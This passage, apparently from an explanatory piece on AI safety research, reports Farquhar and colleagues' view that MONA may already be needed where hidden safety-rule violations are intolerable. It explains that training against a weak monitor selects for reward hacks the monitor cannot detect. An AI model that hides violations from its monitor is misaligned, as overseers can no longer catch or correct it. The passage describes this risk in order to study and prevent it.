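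As an exception, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA might already be necessary in 2025 if a developer couldn't tolerate even rare hidden violations of some safety rule and didn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compared training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the hacks that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.
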